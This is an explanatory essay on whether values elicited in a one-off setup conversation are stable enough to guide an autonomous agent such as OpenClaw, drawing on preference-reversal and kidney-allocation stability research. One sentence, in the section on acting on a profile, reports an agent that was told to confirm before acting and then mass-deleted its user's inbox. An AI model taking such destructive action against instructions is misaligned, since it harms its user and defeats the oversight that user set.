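# Are values stated in a single interview stable enough to guide an autonomous agent?

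## What a one-time values interview produces, and what "stable" means

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on a computer its user controls and acts in that person's email, calendar and messaging accounts. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes the agent as essentially written instructions for a language model, connections to the user's tools, and a timer that lets it start work on its own schedule. The timer lets it act when nobody is at the keyboard, which makes it an autonomous agent, meaning an AI system that acts for a person without that person approving each action. UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes such systems as operating on "standing instructions".

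Some of those instructions concern what the user cares about, and one way to get them is to ask. On its first run, OpenClaw can hold a setup conversation with its user, save the results in text files, and delete the script so that the conversation does not happen again. Whether an agent can safely act on those results for months depends partly on the software, but mostly on how stable people's answers are. Research going back to the 1960s suggests that people form many of their preferences while they answer, so the saved results may depend on the day, the wording and the interviewer.

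### The OpenClaw setup conversation

OpenClaw's description of this conversation changed at least twice during 2026, so any claim about what OpenClaw asks needs a date. In May, its *Agent bootstrapping* page described a short question-and-answer session, one question at a time, after which the agent saved "identity + preferences". By early July, the same page described a free-form conversation instead.

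The July script comes closest to a values interview. In that version of OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template*, the agent and the user first settled the agent's name, "nature", manner and emoji. The agent wrote these to IDENTITY.md, and the user's name, form of address and time zone to USER.md. The two then opened SOUL.md, which holds the agent's persona and boundaries, and talked about what matters to the user, how the user wants the agent to behave, and any limits or preferences. These three short prompts were all the script had on values, and it included no options to compare and no later check.

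By late November even those prompts were gone. Under the newer OpenClaw's *BOOTSTRAP.md template*, the agent asks what the user would like to call it, offers one line about its own manner, generates four avatars to choose from, and asks whether the user wants a minimal set of add-ons or "maximum convenience". It asks nothing about values. The instructions forbid turning the exchange into a questionnaire, and if the user opens with a real task, the agent does that first. The change probably arrived in August, since the release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* mention shortening the first-run identity setup. Users who want an interview can still install ClawHub's *Bootstrap*, a third-party add-on that runs five to eight rounds of conversation and then generates a SOUL.md.

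A stock agent set up in late November 2026 therefore starts with default text but no values stated by its user. Under OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the agent keeps private matters out of shared spaces, checks before taking public actions that nobody requested, and tries to work things out before asking. These defaults are reasonable, but the user never stated them, and the template doesn't distinguish them from lines the user supplied. The agent may also revise the file, as long as it tells the user.

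The agent then adds preferences as it is used. Under OpenClaw's default operating instructions, it writes them into USER.md as orders beginning with words such as "Always", "Never" or "Prefer". This is also a recent change. The May copy of OpenClaw's *USER template* had a loose section prompting the agent to learn over time what its user cares about, what annoys them and what makes them laugh. The October copy replaced that section with a list of dated directives.

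In the July version, OpenClaw counted setup as complete once any one of SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md or USER.md differed from its starter text. The agent saved the names and time zone before discussing what matters to the user, so a conversation that broke off in between could count as complete without any discussion of values.

### From question to action

Suppose that Ines flies several times a year to see her father and wants an agent to book the flights. Thrift and family are important to her. These are *values*, broad goals that a person holds important across situations. She would also rather take a cheap flight with one change than an expensive direct one. That is a *preference*, a ranking of particular options. How much extra she would pay to arrive three hours earlier is a *trade-off*, the amount of one good thing a person would give up for another. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting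 her to state any of this, from a chat to a long questionnaire. The result is a *written value profile*, a text describing what she values, which the agent reads before it acts. In OpenClaw, SOUL.md and USER.md can serve as this profile, though they also contain much else.

Ines has never put a price on an hour of her time. If the agent asks for one, she will come up with a figure, perhaps by thinking of her wage or her last wait in an airport. That figure is a *constructed preference*, which means she put it together while answering rather than recalling it from memory. It may be sensible, but a different starting thought could have led her to a different figure.

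Now suppose the agent asks what matters to her when she travels. She replies that she hates wasting money, and the agent writes "Prefer the cheapest flight." A month later it books an eleven-hour journey with two changes to save $40. No single step looks absurd, but she arrives after her father has gone to bed.

The first problem was the question, which did not cover the trade-off between money and time. Some evidence suggests that questions about goals also miss concerns about how an agent works. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and Wan, 2026) used a language model to help analyse 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about using OpenClaw. The users' values clustered more around the conditions of the agent's work, such as cost, access and oversight, than around its outputs. Users mostly described their values as met when they wrote about what the agent delivered,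 and as unmet when they wrote about supervising it. People who post on Reddit do not represent all users, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each concern is. But an interviewer who asks Ines only about her trips will not learn that she minds the agent reading her bank statements.

What she had just done or heard could also skew her answer. If she had just paid a large credit card bill, she would have thought of money before her father. If the agent had mentioned family first, she might have started with that.

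The agent then rewrote Ines's remark "I hate wasting money" as the order "Prefer the cheapest flight," which left out her reason, the strength of her feeling and every exception she would have made. OpenClaw's format encourages this. Its *User model* page, in a copy from late July, has the heading "Write directives, not observations" and allows one instruction per entry. A blunt order is further from what the person said, but it is easier for a model to follow. That matters because PrefEval, a test the page cites, found that models follow stated preferences much less well as a conversation grows longer. By late November, according to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the agent was also supposed to write current directives without dates and keep the history of a preference in its daily logs. A model that reads only USER.md therefore cannot tell how long ago Ines said she hated wasting money.

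Even if a careful interview produces an accurate profile, the agent can fail to act on it. OpenClaw gives the model at most 4,000 characters of USER.md, so anything past that point has no effect. The model can also lose an instruction it did receive. Willison (2026) relays a case in which a user told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and the agent then mass-deleted the user's inbox.

Researchers who test agents often study this last link alone. In *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate mobile phones, each simulated user has a profile with a field for "stable personal preferences", such as food choices and travel options. The designers generated these profiles with a language model's help and then curated them. This is a fair test of whether an agent uses a profile well, but it assumes the profile is right and doesn't test the earlier links.

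There is a statistical reason to trust those earlier links less than the last one. Suppose Ines's price for an hour of her time is typically $25, but on any given day she might answer $15 or $35. Her answer is then *a = v + e*, where *v* is her typical figure and *e* is that day's random error. If the agent asked her afresh before each of *n* bookings, and the errors were independent, the error in her average answer would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. If it asks only once and she says $15, it undervalues her time by $10 an hour in every booking. Because OpenClaw loads the profile at the start of every session, random error in the interview becomes a consistent bias in everything the agent does afterwards.

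### Four things "stable" can mean

The easiest kind of stability to measure is whether Ines gives the same answer when asked the same question, in the same words, on another day. The kidney allocation studies measured this with choices between patients. But Ines may remember her first answer and repeat it, which would make her values look more stable than they are. She may also have changed her mind between interviews, so a different answer doesn't necessarily mean the interview was flawed.

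In a second sense, an answer is stable if it stays the same when the question is reworded. The agent could ask whether she would pay $60 to save three hours, or whether she would accept three more hours of travel to keep $60. The two flights are the same in both cases. If she takes the faster flight under the first wording and the cheaper one under the second, the answer in the file depends on which wording the agent used. Repeating the same question on another day would not reveal this, because she could answer each wording the same way every week and still choose different flights under the two wordings.

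Changing the interview method alters more than changing the wording does, because it gives Ines a different task. She might rate the importance of saving money on a scale, choose between two itineraries, or name a price for an hour of her time. These answers are hard to compare directly, since a rating of six out of six doesn't imply any particular price for an hour. But an interviewer can check whether one answer predicts another. If Ines says an hour is worth $25 to her, she should choose a flight that saves three hours and costs $60 more, because she values those hours at $75. If she then picks the slower flight, the two methods disagree, and the agent needs a reason to follow one over the other.

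The agent depends on the last meaning, which is that the answer holds in the situation where the agent acts. Ines gave her interview on a quiet Sunday. The agent books her flight in the week her father goes into hospital, when she would pay almost anything to arrive sooner. Repeating the interview on other quiet Sundays will not reveal this, whatever the wording or method, unless somebody asks about emergencies. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests language models on this problem. In its simulated histories, a life event implies a new preference before the user has stated it. The old preference stays among the possible responses, and choosing it counts as a failure to update. OpenClaw's guidance on USER.md cites the result that systems often pick the originally stated preference after the user has changed it.

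An answer can pass all four tests and still be wrong. Ines may say "cheapest" every time, however anyone asks and whatever is going on, because she grew up thinking that spending on comfort is vulgar. She may still regret it on every trip. Or she may wrongly believe that the cheapest fare includes her suitcase. Consistent answers show that something steady produced them, but it could as easily be a habit or a mistake as a value.

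Answers can also change without much harm. If two flights are about equally good for her, she may choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday, and lose almost nothing whichever one the agent books. A count of changed answers is therefore a poor measure of harm without some idea of how much harm each wrong choice would do.

How much an error matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose an agent using the profile picks the flight Ines would want 85 times in 100. If it only moves that flight to the top of a list, she spends a few seconds scrolling past each of the 15 misses. If it buys a $400 nonrefundable ticket, and a wrong ticket is worthless to her, the expected loss is 0.15 × $400, or $60 per booking. Asking her first would usually be less of a burden. Roughly, an answer is stable enough to act on without asking when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would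 cause is less than the burden of interrupting her. Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents traded employees' belongings for them, is towards the low-stakes end of that range. A profile that is reliable enough there could be far too unreliable for an agent that can move its user's savings.

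## Deciding what to ask: values people already hold and values they form while answering

An interviewer can ask Ines whether she likes an aisle seat, what an hour of her time is worth, and whether family matters more to her than thrift. She will answer all three, and the agent can save the answers in the same file. But she has probably known for years whether she likes an aisle seat, while she may work out what an hour is worth only when asked. Which questions belong in the interview depends on whether each will get an answer she already holds or one she forms on the spot, and psychologists and economists have argued about that since around 1970.

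### Three views of what an interviewer finds

In 1990, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used a joke about three baseball umpires to lay out the possibilities. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic uses the joke as an epigraph in *The Construction of Preference* (1995).

The umpire who calls pitches as he sees them represents people whose values exist, like body temperature, and who report them as best they can, possibly with some bias. If Ines's price for an hour is like that, the interviewer should get closer to the true figure by asking in several ways and correcting for known biases. The umpire who calls pitches as they are represents people who know their values exactly, and for them one plain question is enough.

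If the last umpire is right, Ines's price for an hour is a constructed preference, one she forms while answering. Repeating the question and averaging her answers would then show more precisely what answer that question tends to produce, but the average wouldn't approach a price she already held, because she had none before she was asked. Tversky and Thaler thought this view best fitted the research they reviewed.

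Most interviewers act as if people already hold the values they are asked about. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want* (first published in 1980), called it an "article of faith" among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questioning brings them out. On that assumption, the method of asking reveals opinions without shaping them. An agent that saves an answer without the question makes the same assumption.

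### One pair of bets

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested the assumption with gambles. These suit the purpose because every relevant fact fits on one line, so nobody can blame a changed answer on new information. One pair from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, looked like this:

- The safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
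- The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average, the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet they would rather play from each of several pairs like this one. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

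Across the six pairs reported, the students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they then put a higher price on the long shot, even though someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it. This is a *preference reversal*, in which the same person ranks the same two options one way when choosing and the other way when pricing. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet.

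Careless answers should produce reversals in both directions, but students who had chosen the long shot priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic also modeled what would happen if carelessness caused all the reversals. Let *p* be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, and suppose students slip at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. No value of *p* fits the first experiment, because *p*(1 − *p*) would have to equal 0.295 and it can't exceed 0.25. Indifference doesn't explain the results either, since students who reversed had reported feeling as strongly about their choices as students who didn't.

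Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people start from different information in the two tasks. People choosing between two bets can compare their odds, but when they price a single bet, the obvious starting point is the amount to win, and they adjust down from there (an instance of anchoring). The safe bet's $4 prize is already close to the right price, while the long shot's $16 prize has to be adjusted down to about $4. People stopped too soon, asking on average $3.56 more for the long shots than their expected value. When another group named the most they would pay to *buy* each bet, prices were lower and reversals were less common, but most people still reversed more often in the predicted direction than in the other.

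In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money. They made each choice and set each price three times, and on the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. To reward honest pricing, a roulette wheel determined an offer, and the student sold at that offer if it was at least the price he had named. A false price could therefore only lose him a good sale or commit him to a bad one. Six students still reversed whenever they chose the safe bet, and five did so some of the time.

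The experimenters then tried to talk these eleven out of this pattern. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion, three did so only after being shown how the pattern could cost them money, and two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic released a transcript of one such demonstration. The student had priced a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, yet always chose the safe bet. Lichtenstein proposed to sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 401. He would end up with no bet and 149 fewer points, and she could then repeat the trades.

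He saw the problem immediately and agreed that his answers didn't fit together. But he said he would not be happier playing the long shot, and that cutting its price to 399 would be "just to make myself look rational". This case is awkward for anyone writing a profile, because both answers were sincere, he had given each several times, and repeating the interview would have confirmed them. An agent that traded on both answers could lose his money in this way.

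### Attempts to remove the effect

Standard economic theory assumes that preferences don't depend on how people are asked, so economists had good reason to hope the result was an artefact. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit it, at least as it applied to economics. As Slovic recounts, they designed their experiments around thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, one of which was that people might behave oddly for psychologists. They added special incentives, controlled for income and task order, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Later teams still found reversals when they raised the stakes, put the cash on a desk in front of participants, or let them trade the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found the effect in a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of the people who chose a safe bet put a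 higher price on the long shot.

These reversals could mean that people's preferences run in a circle, or that choosing and pricing disagree. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations in 1990 by adding a sum of cash to the choices. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6. She is then offered a choice between $5 and the long shot. If she takes the $5, she had overpriced the long shot, in the sense that her price was higher than her choices implied, though this doesn't show that her choices were right. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. The other 90% came from a disagreement between the two methods, and overpriced long shots accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the reversals.

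The effect also appears outside gambling. Slovic describes people choosing between $1,600 in eighteen months and $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but 75% of the time they put a higher cash value on the later one. One cause seems to be that people focus more on dollar amounts when they have to answer in dollars. When researchers replaced cash prizes with prizes such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

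Another cause is more relevant to a values interview. When people choose, they look for a reason, and the most important feature of an option gives them one. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their figures implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. In a different experiment, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

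Ines might well do something similar. If the agent asks whether she would rather have dinner with her father or save $60, she has a good reason to pick dinner. If it asks what three hours are worth, she starts by thinking in dollars and may say $40. The agent would then have two conflicting answers about the same flight, and each would seem to report what she values.

Slovic concluded that when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery, people do not read their preferences off a "master list". They build them by focusing on the most prominent feature, ignoring small differences, or simplifying the decision in some other way. Nothing in the experiments suggests that Ines invents her liking for an aisle seat each time she books. Where Slovic's conclusion does apply, the interviewer is partly responsible for the answer. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic,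 writing about surveys of environmental values, wanted survey designers to work as "architects" rather than as "archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there".

### Discovered and inherent preferences

Plott still believed that people have underlying preferences after he failed to remove the reversals. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that each person has coherent preferences but may not act on them when a task is new. With enough incentive and practice, the biases wear off and the person makes considered choices that reflect what they wanted all along. On this account, Lichtenstein and Slovic tested their students before the students had learned to act on their preferences.

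Some market experiments support him. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared people's decisions in market and non-market settings and examined the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback. Slovic credits this experiment and an earlier one by Chu and Chu with finally eliminating the reversals, in markets that combined repetition and feedback with harsh penalties for inconsistency.

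Those penalties make the result hard to interpret. The student in the transcript could have escaped the trap by lowering one price or switching his choice, but he thought neither would be honest. When a market that charges people for inconsistency makes them consistent, it could be teaching them a preference they didn't have before. But Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls experiments with Cubitt, Loomes and Starmer in which violations of standard theory often persisted even after repeated, paid experience, sometimes in markets.

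Kahneman objected that Plott credited consistent choices to underlying rationality and used psychology only to explain the lapses. He compared this to studying vision by investigating only illusions, as if accurate sight needed no explanation. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge correctly in clear air. If one process produces both consistent and inconsistent answers, an interviewer can't assume that the consistent ones reflect values the person already held.

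Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), makes a different case for preferences that exist before anyone asks. He accepts that preference construction often matters, but argues that much of the evidence for it shows only that people struggle to judge features and trade-offs in isolation, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. A person may not know whether a "medium" pillow would suit them and still sleep better on one every night. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on the paper, summarises Simonson as saying that researchers exaggerated construction by choosing methods likely to produce it, and that *inherent preferences*, some of them dormant, are common and important.

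This is a fair complaint about the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic chose their pairs to bring out reversals, so the 73% figure is weak evidence of how often people contradict themselves over ordinary purchases. But the complaint is less helpful to an interviewer, because if Ines has a dormant liking for night trains, no question about them will reliably reveal it before she has taken one. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, objects that "inherent" is unclear and that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences.

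### What evidence would separate these accounts

More reversal experiments of the original kind would not settle the matter. The earlier formula for Ines's hourly price needs another term, *b*, for the bias of the method used, so it becomes *a = v + b + e*, where *v* is now her true figure. Comparing a price with a choice shows only the difference between the two methods' biases. The data would look the same if *v* did not exist and each method had its own typical answer.

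Steady answers are also weak evidence that a person already held a value, since people can construct a preference the same way every time. An answer that fades quickly is stronger evidence that the person formed it while answering. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) examined how long preferences last after people construct them while making a decision and concluded, as its title indicates, that they are transient. If one of Ines's answers fades within days, the agent should not still be following it in six months.

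A better test of Plott's hypothesis could have half the participants practise by pricing and half by choosing, with everyone experiencing the results and nobody penalised for inconsistency. If both groups ended up with the same trade-off, that would be good evidence that they had discovered a preference, but if each group settled on its own trade-off, practice would have built the preference. For Simonson's case, the useful evidence would be a measure, taken before people try an option, that predicts how much they will like it however the seller presents it. Even this would not be decisive, because construction can also affect how much people enjoy what they get, as *Preference construction and preference stability* points out.

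In correspondence that Sugden published, Kahneman suggested a simpler check, which is to show people both of their answers and see which one they keep. He had tried this informally by asking people whether they would buy another theatre ticket if they had lost theirs, and whether they would still buy one if they had lost the same amount in cash. People asked about the lost ticket first often said no, then said yes to the lost cash and went back to change their first answer. People asked about the lost cash first said yes and stuck with it. People tended to settle on yes in either order, which is some reason to treat it as the answer they would stand by.

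With other questions, the check did not show which answer to keep. When Kahneman showed people that they had answered the same problem differently depending on whether its outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost, they were "dumbfounded" and had no sense that either answer was truer. These were informal observations, and Sugden doubts that people have a "true self" whose answers an interviewer could look for. But the check is quick, and an interviewer can use it without settling that dispute. If Ines sees that she chose dinner with her father and also priced three hours at $40, she may know at once which answer she wants the agent to follow. If she doesn't know, the agent should not act on either.

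### From worked-out answers to basic values

None of these accounts has to be true of every question. In *Value Elicitation* (1991), Baruch Fischhoff placed questions along a range. At one end, people hold *articulated values*, meaning they have already worked out an answer and the interviewer only has to avoid distorting it. At the other end, people hold only *basic values* and have to derive an answer from them during the interview. In between, they have stable views on parts of the question but have never put them together.

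Fischhoff also described when people are more likely to have a worked-out value before they are asked. The issue should be familiar, affect them personally, and have few consequences that are certain and easy to compare. They should also have met it in more than one form. A question about aisle seats meets all these conditions. A question about how much Ines would pay to arrive three hours sooner in a family emergency meets few of them, because she may have faced that decision once or never, and she doesn't normally measure what is at stake in money.

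If Ines already has a worked-out answer, a long interview full of comparisons and prompts could lead her to abandon it. If she has only basic values, she will answer a quick question quickly and leave out most of what she cares about, and a stranger reading the file couldn't tell that answer from a considered one.

Sometimes people don't have even a partial view on a question. Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used a survey that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On an abstract question about how far government should leave housing and electric power to private business, many people moved back and forth between the two sides. Their answers matched about as well four years apart as two years apart, though they should have matched less well over the longer period if people had been changing their minds. Converse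 concluded that a small group had firm opinions and that most of the others answered as if at random, even though the interviewers had invited them to say they had no opinion.

Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions could produce much the same pattern among people who did have opinions. An almost random answer can't guide an agent, whether the fault lies with the person or the question, but a clearer question can help only if the person has an opinion. People also like to be helpful, so an agent that asks Ines which carbon offset scheme she prefers will probably get a name even if she has no preference.

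### Broad values last, but they rarely settle a choice

Broad values hold up better over time. Researchers usually measure them with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, developed by Shalom Schwartz and colleagues. It describes people by what matters to them, such as living somewhere safe or helping those around them, and respondents rate how similar each person is to themselves. Several portraits cover each value, so one odd answer has a limited effect on the result. When the same adults complete this questionnaire or similar scales years apart, they generally keep much, but not all, of their position relative to others. Someone who cares more about security than most people do will probably still do so some years later.

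Researchers report this stability as a test-retest correlation, which is easy to overrate. Suppose the correlation for some value is 0.7 and the scores follow a bell curve. If one of two randomly chosen people scores higher the first time, that person will also score higher the second time in about 75% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 67%. The correlation also compares people with each other. If everybody came to care less about thrift by the same amount, the correlation would not change. It also doesn't directly show whether Ines still puts family above thrift, which is the information her agent needs. The evidence also doesn't carry over to a setup conversation that consists of asking "what matters to you?" once and saving a sentence.

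Still, suppose the agent has measured Ines's broad values well, and family and thrift will both matter to her for years. It must now choose between a fast flight and one that takes three hours longer and costs $60 less. It should buy the fast one if an hour is worth more than $20 to her. The agent can't infer whether it is from knowing that she cares about both family and thrift, or even that she puts family first. That ranking would settle the choice only if she would pay any price for any amount of extra time with her father, and she wouldn't.

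The questions that would decide a booking ask for a trade-off, and in the reversal experiments, people's trade-offs depended on the method of asking. The main difficulty in deciding what to ask is therefore that durable answers leave most bookings undecided, while answers that would decide them may not last.

This problem is limited because not every booking requires a trade-off. If one flight is both cheaper and faster, and no worse in any other way she cares about, the agent can buy it based on her broad values alone. The agent can also use those values to rule out options, or to choose which features to mention when it asks her to decide. Precise trade-offs matter only for the remaining bookings, and an interviewer can limit the hard questions to the trade-offs that come up most often.

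### A rule for sorting interview topics

Before writing any questions, the interviewer can take each topic through these steps and stop at the first that fits.

1. *Has the person made this choice often and lived with the results?* If so, ask directly and save the answer as an instruction. Ines's aisle seat belongs here.

2. *Does the person refuse to make the trade at all?* Find out whether the trade-off is hard or forbidden. Decision Research's *Choices and Preferences* describes work by Robin Gregory on this distinction: help with the decision may be useful when a trade-off is merely difficult, but when it is taboo, the interviewer must respect the refusal. If Ines will not miss the anniversary of her mother's death for any saving, the agent should save that as a limit and stop asking for a price.

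3. *Would the person need to try the option to know?* Then arrange a trial where one is cheap and reversible, and ask afterwards. *Rethinking value elicitation for personal consequential decisions* (1999) agrees with the organisation theorist James March that people discover their values best by choosing and experimenting. One night train will teach Ines more than ten questions about night trains.

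4. *Does the person care about both sides of the trade-off without having worked out the balance?* Ask for it in two ways, such as a choice between two real itineraries and a price for the hours saved. If the answers agree, save them along with the questions that produced them. If they disagree, show the person both and ask which one the agent should follow.

5. *Is the person still unable to say, or not interested?* Save no preference. The agent can ask again when a real booking depends on it, and by then Ines will know why she is travelling.

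## Measuring how often answers change

Suppose the agent asks Ines to choose between a direct flight and one that takes three hours longer and costs $60 less, and she picks the direct flight. Her answer doesn't show whether she would pick it almost every time or only slightly more often than not. To find out, somebody has to ask her again on other days, enough times to estimate how often she picks it. Surveys that collect people's values for AI systems almost never do this. The most detailed evidence from repeated questioning comes from two studies of people's choices about who should get a kidney.

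### Choosing between kidney patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs, and people could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. To make them harder to recognise, the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients between left and right.

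Three of the six pairs were easy, and over 99% of the choices in them went to the same patient. The other three were meant to divide people. In one of them, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and could work 10 hours a week afterwards. The second would gain 20 years, could work 30 hours a week and had waited two years longer. People chose the first patient 63% of the time.

The researchers measured *response stability*, the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80%. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, response stability averaged about 99% for the easy pairs and 86% to 88% for the contested ones, so people departed from their usual answer to a contested pair 12% to 14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives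 a range of 10% to 18% across both experiments, which is wider than its tables support. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with many more people. They analysed 404 participants who had completed three to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Each session again had 60 pairs, including six that appeared twice per session. Eight facts described each patient, and the six repeated pairs differed in how evenly those facts were split. In the most lopsided pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the most balanced pairs the split was four to four. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and least often on the lopsided pairs. (In one sentence the paper defines response stability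 as the share of answers that *depart* from the usual one, but its formula matches the definition above.)

Response stability is easy to misread because it can't fall below 50%, and even random answers will average more than that over a few askings, since one answer will usually come up more often by luck. Someone who answers by flipping a coin will score about 66% on average if asked six times, and 75% if asked twice. An average stability of 75% is therefore no evidence of a preference when each question was asked only twice.

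Response stability also differs from the chance that two answers match. If Ines gives her usual answer 85% of the time, two of her answers will differ about 26% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). Papers report both figures as "instability", so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

The people in these studies probably changed their answers less often than most people would. Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 participants and kept only those who passed the attention checks and came back at least twice. But few people have ever had to allocate a kidney, while Ines has booked flights for years and may be surer of what she wants. The kidney figures are a good reason to test her answers, but we can't use them to predict how often hers would change.

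### Close calls change most

Carelessness, which an interviewer could fix by asking people to slow down, doesn't explain much of the change in answers. In the larger experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For each of the contested pairs, the median was eight seconds for those answers and six for the usual ones. Leaving out the fastest answers hardly changed the average stability. Misclicks don't explain much either, because a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

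The number of facts to compare made no clear difference to stability. One of the easy pairs differed on all five facts, as the contested pairs did, and people's answers to it were still 99% stable. How close the decision was for that person mattered more.

To measure closeness, both teams used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning choices into scores. It gives each fact a weight for each person and adds up the weighted facts to get a score for each patient. If *d* is the difference between the two scores and *P* is the probability of choosing the higher-scoring patient, then

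ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *d*

When the scores are equal, *P* is 50%. A difference of 1.7 makes it about 85%, and a difference of 4.6 makes it 99%. In this model, someone can keep the same weights for years and still change their answers when the scores are close.

Among the contested pairs, Boerstler and colleagues found that people tended to answer more consistently when the estimated difference between the options was larger (a correlation of 0.43). This is partly circular, because they estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. Changing an answer to a pair would make its options seem closer for that person. Keswani and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating the weights from the other pairs only, and still found that answers were less stable when the options were close.

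This makes it hard to find Ines's price for an hour. She will always pay $10 to save three hours and never pay $500. Those answers are stable, but they show only that her price is between about $3 and $167 an hour. The agent could narrow the range by asking about amounts near her real price, but she is most likely to waver on those questions. Boerstler and colleagues point out the same problem with the kidney choices, where the answers that reveal most about how a person decides are also the least reliable.

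Ines loses little by wavering between two nearly equal flights. But the kidney patients would care very much which of them was chosen, even if the person choosing did not. The same is true whenever an agent's choice affects someone other than its user, for example if it decides which of Ines's two brothers to ask for help with their father.

### Does the person's way of deciding change too?

The six repeated pairs show whether people repeat particular answers. Keswani and colleagues also wanted to know whether people kept deciding in the same way. They trained a simple statistical model on each person's 60 answers from each session, and had the models from different sessions predict that person's choice in 10,000 random pairs. *Model stability* is how often two such models agree, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce:

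model stability = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 85% of pairs and chance would give 50%, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.7. Measured model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

Sixty answers are so few that two models of the same person could disagree even if the person had not changed. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how often this happens by inventing a respondent that always followed the same list of rules, such as "give the kidney to whoever has waited longer". They generated its answers to the participants' questions and trained a model on each session. In the larger experiment, models of the invented respondent agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 80% for models of the same real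 person and 73% for models of two different people. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could therefore come from fitting models to so few answers.

Boerstler and colleagues treat the remaining nine-point gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. That goes a little too far, because the invented respondent never wavered, and a real person who wavered on close calls would score below 89% even with fixed weights. Still, people's models agreed with their own models from other days only about six points more often than with a stranger's, a strikingly small difference.

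Keswani and colleagues then split their participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied on few facts, and increasingly on the most important one |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Started with more facts, then narrowed down in the same way |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept using many facts |
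| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Used the most facts and kept changing their weights |

The table shows that people above the median on one kind of instability are usually above it on the other. It doesn't show how many people are unstable in absolute terms, because a split at the median always puts about half of them on each side.

The researchers also trained AI models to predict the participants' answers. When they trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were less stable on both measures than for people who were more stable on both. When they fine-tuned one language model on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model made more errors than the neural networks in every group.

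Some of this gap is unavoidable. If Ines gives her usual answer 85% of the time and departs from it at random, even an agent that understands her perfectly will wrongly predict about 15% of her answers. For the same reason, researchers who simulated 1,000 people from interviews compared the simulations' accuracy with how consistently those people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

Keswani and colleagues also trained a model on one session and tested it on later sessions. For people who were less stable on both measures, the error rate rose as more questions passed since the training session. The rise was clear for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and narrowly missed statistical significance for the second. Constant noise can't explain this, because it would make answers as hard to predict on the second day as on the eighth. Either these people were changing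 how they decided, or they were becoming less consistent as the study went on. All five sessions took a little over eight days on average, whereas a values profile may have to last for months.

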